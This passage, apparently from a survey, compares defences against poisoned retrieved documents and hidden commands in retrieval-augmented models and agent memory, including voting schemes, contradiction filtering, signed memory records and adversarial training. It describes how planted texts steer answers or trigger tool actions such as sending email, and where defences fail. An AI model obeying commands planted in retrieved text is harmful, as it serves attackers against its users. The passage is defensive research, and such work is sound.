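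Certified accuracy fell as the number of planted texts rose, reaching zero when five of the ten texts were planted. Actual attacks with one planted text, including hidden commands, succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without a defence. Keyword voting needs eleven model calls instead of one, but ten of them involve only one text each. Across both methods, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

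*GRADA* (2025) argues that both ways of combining answers discard useful, unpoisoned documents. Results on biographies support this for keyword voting, which lowered the score by almost ten points even with no attack. A list of keywords can hold a short answer but not a paragraph such as a biography.

### Removing texts that contradict the majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the main model answer from each text alone, but uses these answers only to decide which texts to keep. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction, and the software then finds the largest set of texts whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked texts. The main model reads the chosen texts together and writes the final answer, so it can still use their details.

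For ten texts, this takes ten separate answers, up to 45 contradiction checks and one final answer. The table compares it with RobustRAG's keyword voting, using GPT-4o-mini and one text that contains a hidden command.

| Task and defence | No attack | Command in the top-ranked text | Command in the tenth text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, none | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
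| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, none | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The guarantee here covers which texts are selected, not whether the answer is correct. If the checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half the texts are poisoned, the chosen set contains exactly the honest texts. If the checker can make mistakes, the theorem requires that at most one-fifth of the texts be poisoned. The chance that a poisoned text gets through then shrinks exponentially as k grows, but the theorem gives no figure for a list as short as ten.

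The conditions on the checker are demanding. With eight honest texts and two poisoned ones, for example, a checker would meet them if it wrongly reported a contradiction between honest answers less than 5% of the time and missed a real contradiction less than about 17% of the time. With 40 honest texts, the limit on false reports falls below 1.3%. Shen and colleagues' checker labels about 91% of cases correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, but one confusing text could cause errors in many pairs at once.

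For longer lists, Shen and colleagues sample small groups of texts, choosing higher-ranked ones more often, and look for contradictions between the groups' answers. On questions where every retrieved text was relevant, this version still did reasonably well with 40% of the 50 texts poisoned. But the poisoned texts were the last 20 on the list, which together account for less than 4% of the draws under the paper's default weights, while the top text alone accounts for 10%. Ranking gives protection if attackers find it hard to reach the top, as they may in web search, but in embedding search planted texts often rank first.

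### A majority in embedding space

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extra model calls by taking the majority before the model reads anything. It forms every subset of n texts from the K retrieved ones and represents each subset by its texts' embeddings. It then finds the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets. The model receives an average of that subset's embeddings, weighted by similarity to the question.

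The certificate needs the subsets without poison to be a majority:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n},$$

where ε is the number of poisoned texts. In most of the experiments K is 8 and n is 3. One poisoned text leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20. A plain vote among eight texts can survive three poisoned ones. Voting on subsets tolerates fewer because each poisoned text contaminates every subset that contains it.

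Tan and colleagues certify an upper bound on the angle by which an attack can move the embedding of the chosen subset. Averaged over the questions in each test, the bound under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Some of these bounds exceed 90 degrees and would still allow the attack to replace the original meaning with an unrelated one. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same.

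The measured results are much better than the bound suggests. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, CorruptRAG, a one-text attack described earlier, succeeded at most 6% of the time across six models and three datasets. But a lower attack success rate didn't always come with higher accuracy. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG, yet accuracy under attack was 37% with PRA-RAG and 56% with RobustRAG. PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question and RobustRAG about 26.

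### Random samples from an agent's memory

Sharma's defence combines two protections. In one, the server adds a cryptographic signature to each record that the agent stores, and retrieval ignores records without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database. It can't stop an attacker who plants memories by talking to the agent, because the agent stores those records itself and the server signs them.

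The second protection is a vote over random samples. The system retrieves 20 records and answers the question five times, each time from five records chosen at random. A judge model labels each answer, and the most common label wins. If one of the 20 records is poisoned, a given run includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. Even if every such run gives the attacker's answer, the chance that this happens in at least three of the five runs is

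$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom5i(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i}\approx10.4\%.$$

With two poisoned records the bound is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. To keep it near 10%, the system must retrieve about 19 records for each poisoned one. The proof also does not cover ties, such as a vote with two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither.

In 450 trials with one poisoned record among the 20 or so retrieved, the attack succeeded against the defence 8.0% of the time. When the attacker had to plant the record through conversation, the defence cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. A rival defence, which compared the agent's answer with one written without memory, did slightly better in the first test, where the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time, but it has no certificate. It uses the model's own knowledge when the two answers differ, so it would presumably also discard many unpoisoned records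 about company policy.

Each question needs ten model calls, five to answer and five to judge. On ordinary questions, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 85%. That test used a store of ten honest records, so each run had access to half of them. With 20 records retrieved, a fact found in only one of them would be missing from three-quarters of the runs. The judge also needs the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't normally have, so the system would have to group answers by meaning instead.

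### Stopping documents from reading one another

Developers can also separate the texts inside a single model call. In an ordinary prompt, each token can attend to everything before it, so the tokens of a legitimate page can take in information from a planted post that comes before it. A sparse attention pattern can block this by letting each document's tokens attend only to their own document, while the answer's tokens still attend to every document. This needs no extra model calls and saves some computation.

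Blocking these links stops a planted text from changing how the model represents the honest ones, but it doesn't limit the planted text's influence on the answer. If the answer token's attention score is 0 for each of nine honest texts and 10 for a planted one, the planted text gets 99.96% of the weight. In next-token voting it would get one vote in ten, because each text's prediction is turned into probabilities before the software adds them. The attention pattern alone therefore gives no certificate. A planted command, or a claim that the honest texts are outdated, can also still affect the answer tokens, so this separation should protect less well against one-text attacks than separate calls do.

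The defences give very different guarantees for the same list of ten items, two of them poisoned. The SMSR row assumes that the system samples five of the ten items in each of five runs.

| Defence | Guarantee | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword voting | The answer stays right if the certification program finds it right for every keyword set the attacker can produce | 11 |
| ReliabilityRAG | No poisoned text gets through if the contradiction checker is perfect | 11, plus up to 45 checks by a smaller model |
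| PRA-RAG, subsets of three | None, because only 56 of 120 subsets are clean | 1, plus embeddings |
| SMSR | The attacker's answer wins at most 92% of the time | 10 |
| Sparse attention alone | None | 1 |

### What voting can't fix

If most of the texts that state an answer are poisoned, the vote will pick the attacker's answer. *TrustRAG* (2025) raises this objection to earlier defences and removes suspicious clusters of similar texts before the model answers. Shen and colleagues reply that attackers will write texts that resemble the honest ones, so the poison need not form a separate cluster. Information about where a text came from may be harder to fake. Hwang, Park and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use cross-checking to estimate how reliable each source is and give priority to the reliable ones. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*,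 look for groups of memory records that share writers or were written in a sudden burst. They can bound how often their system flags clean records, but not how often it misses poisoned ones.

Reading texts separately can also lose answers that depend on several of them. If one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither page alone shows where the film's director was born. Larger groups help, but they leave fewer votes. Ten texts make five groups of two. Two planted texts can corrupt two groups, so the other three must all agree. Groups of three leave only four votes, so no certificate is possible against two planted texts in different groups. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the surviving texts together, but in the experiments it first removed any text that couldn't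 answer the question alone, which could remove both film pages.

The measured loss is less clear. In Tan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require several texts, RobustRAG's clean accuracy was two points higher than ordinary RAG's with Mistral-7B but eleven points lower with Vicuna-7B. The models may be able to answer some of these questions from one text or from what they learned in training.

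When there are few honest sources, the correct answer has little or no margin in the vote, however carefully the system counts. With one honest text and one planted one, RobustRAG can't certify the answer, and ReliabilityRAG keeps whichever text ranks higher. Retrieving more texts helps only if some of them state the answer. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy improved as the number of retrieved texts rose, but improved less beyond ten, probably because lower-ranked pages added little relevant information. A system could also decline to answer when the vote is close, which would protect the user but let an attacker block answers.

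A vote can also reject the truth. If the shop changed its return period last month, several older pages may outvote the one announcing the change. Voting treats this page the same way as a planted text that falsely claims a change. To tell them apart, the system needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a trustworthy date or a record of who may edit the shop's pages.

An agent's work often involves a sequence of tool calls, which a vote on answers doesn't cover. Sharma's certificate, for example, covers only an agent's responses to questions. A system could vote on every action, but honest runs may choose different valid actions and split the vote. Small risks also add up over many votes. An attacker with a 10.4% chance of winning each vote has a 67% chance of winning at least one of ten independent votes. The model must also have no access to tools while it reads each text alone, because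 a hidden command could otherwise make it send an email or delete a file before the vote.

### Training a model to resist poisoned context

Another approach is to train the model itself to discount poison. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) tests this on a small transformer that learns which action is best from a record of its past actions and rewards. In the simplest task, the transformer repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown average rewards, and an attacker alters the reward the transformer sees on a random 40% of steps. During training, a group of attackers learns to mislead the transformer while it learns to find the best option anyway.

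The table shows regret, the reward lost over 500 steps compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would lose about 167.

| Learner | Regret with no attack | Regret against an attacker trained on that learner |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| The same transformer without it | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| A standard method designed to resist corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
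| Thompson sampling, a standard method with no such protection | 8.7 | 94.3 |

A plain average fails here even though most rewards are uncorrupted, because the attacker can shift one option's observed average by roughly 1.2, while the true averages differ by at most 1. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the trained network learns which patterns of reward are plausible and corrects for the attack. When the options' rewards depend on two shared numbers, a learner can use related evidence to resist being misled, as in the coin puzzle. The network's regret under attack in that setting was 2.5, compared with 35.4 for a standard method designed to resist corruption, which fits their explanation.

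The attacker in this experiment can't choose which steps to corrupt, so each option keeps a majority of uncorrupted rewards on average. Someone who plants documents, however, can concentrate them around one question.

Protection also depended on the attackers used in training. Networks trained against fixed attackers had a regret of 88.1 against attackers that adapted to the networks' behaviour. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised regret when there was no attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

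Unlike voting, this training adds no model calls when the system is in use, but it gives no certificate. It also requires someone to supply the best action for each training task. That is easy when a simulator provides every option's true reward, and much harder for an agent that answers open questions from the web.
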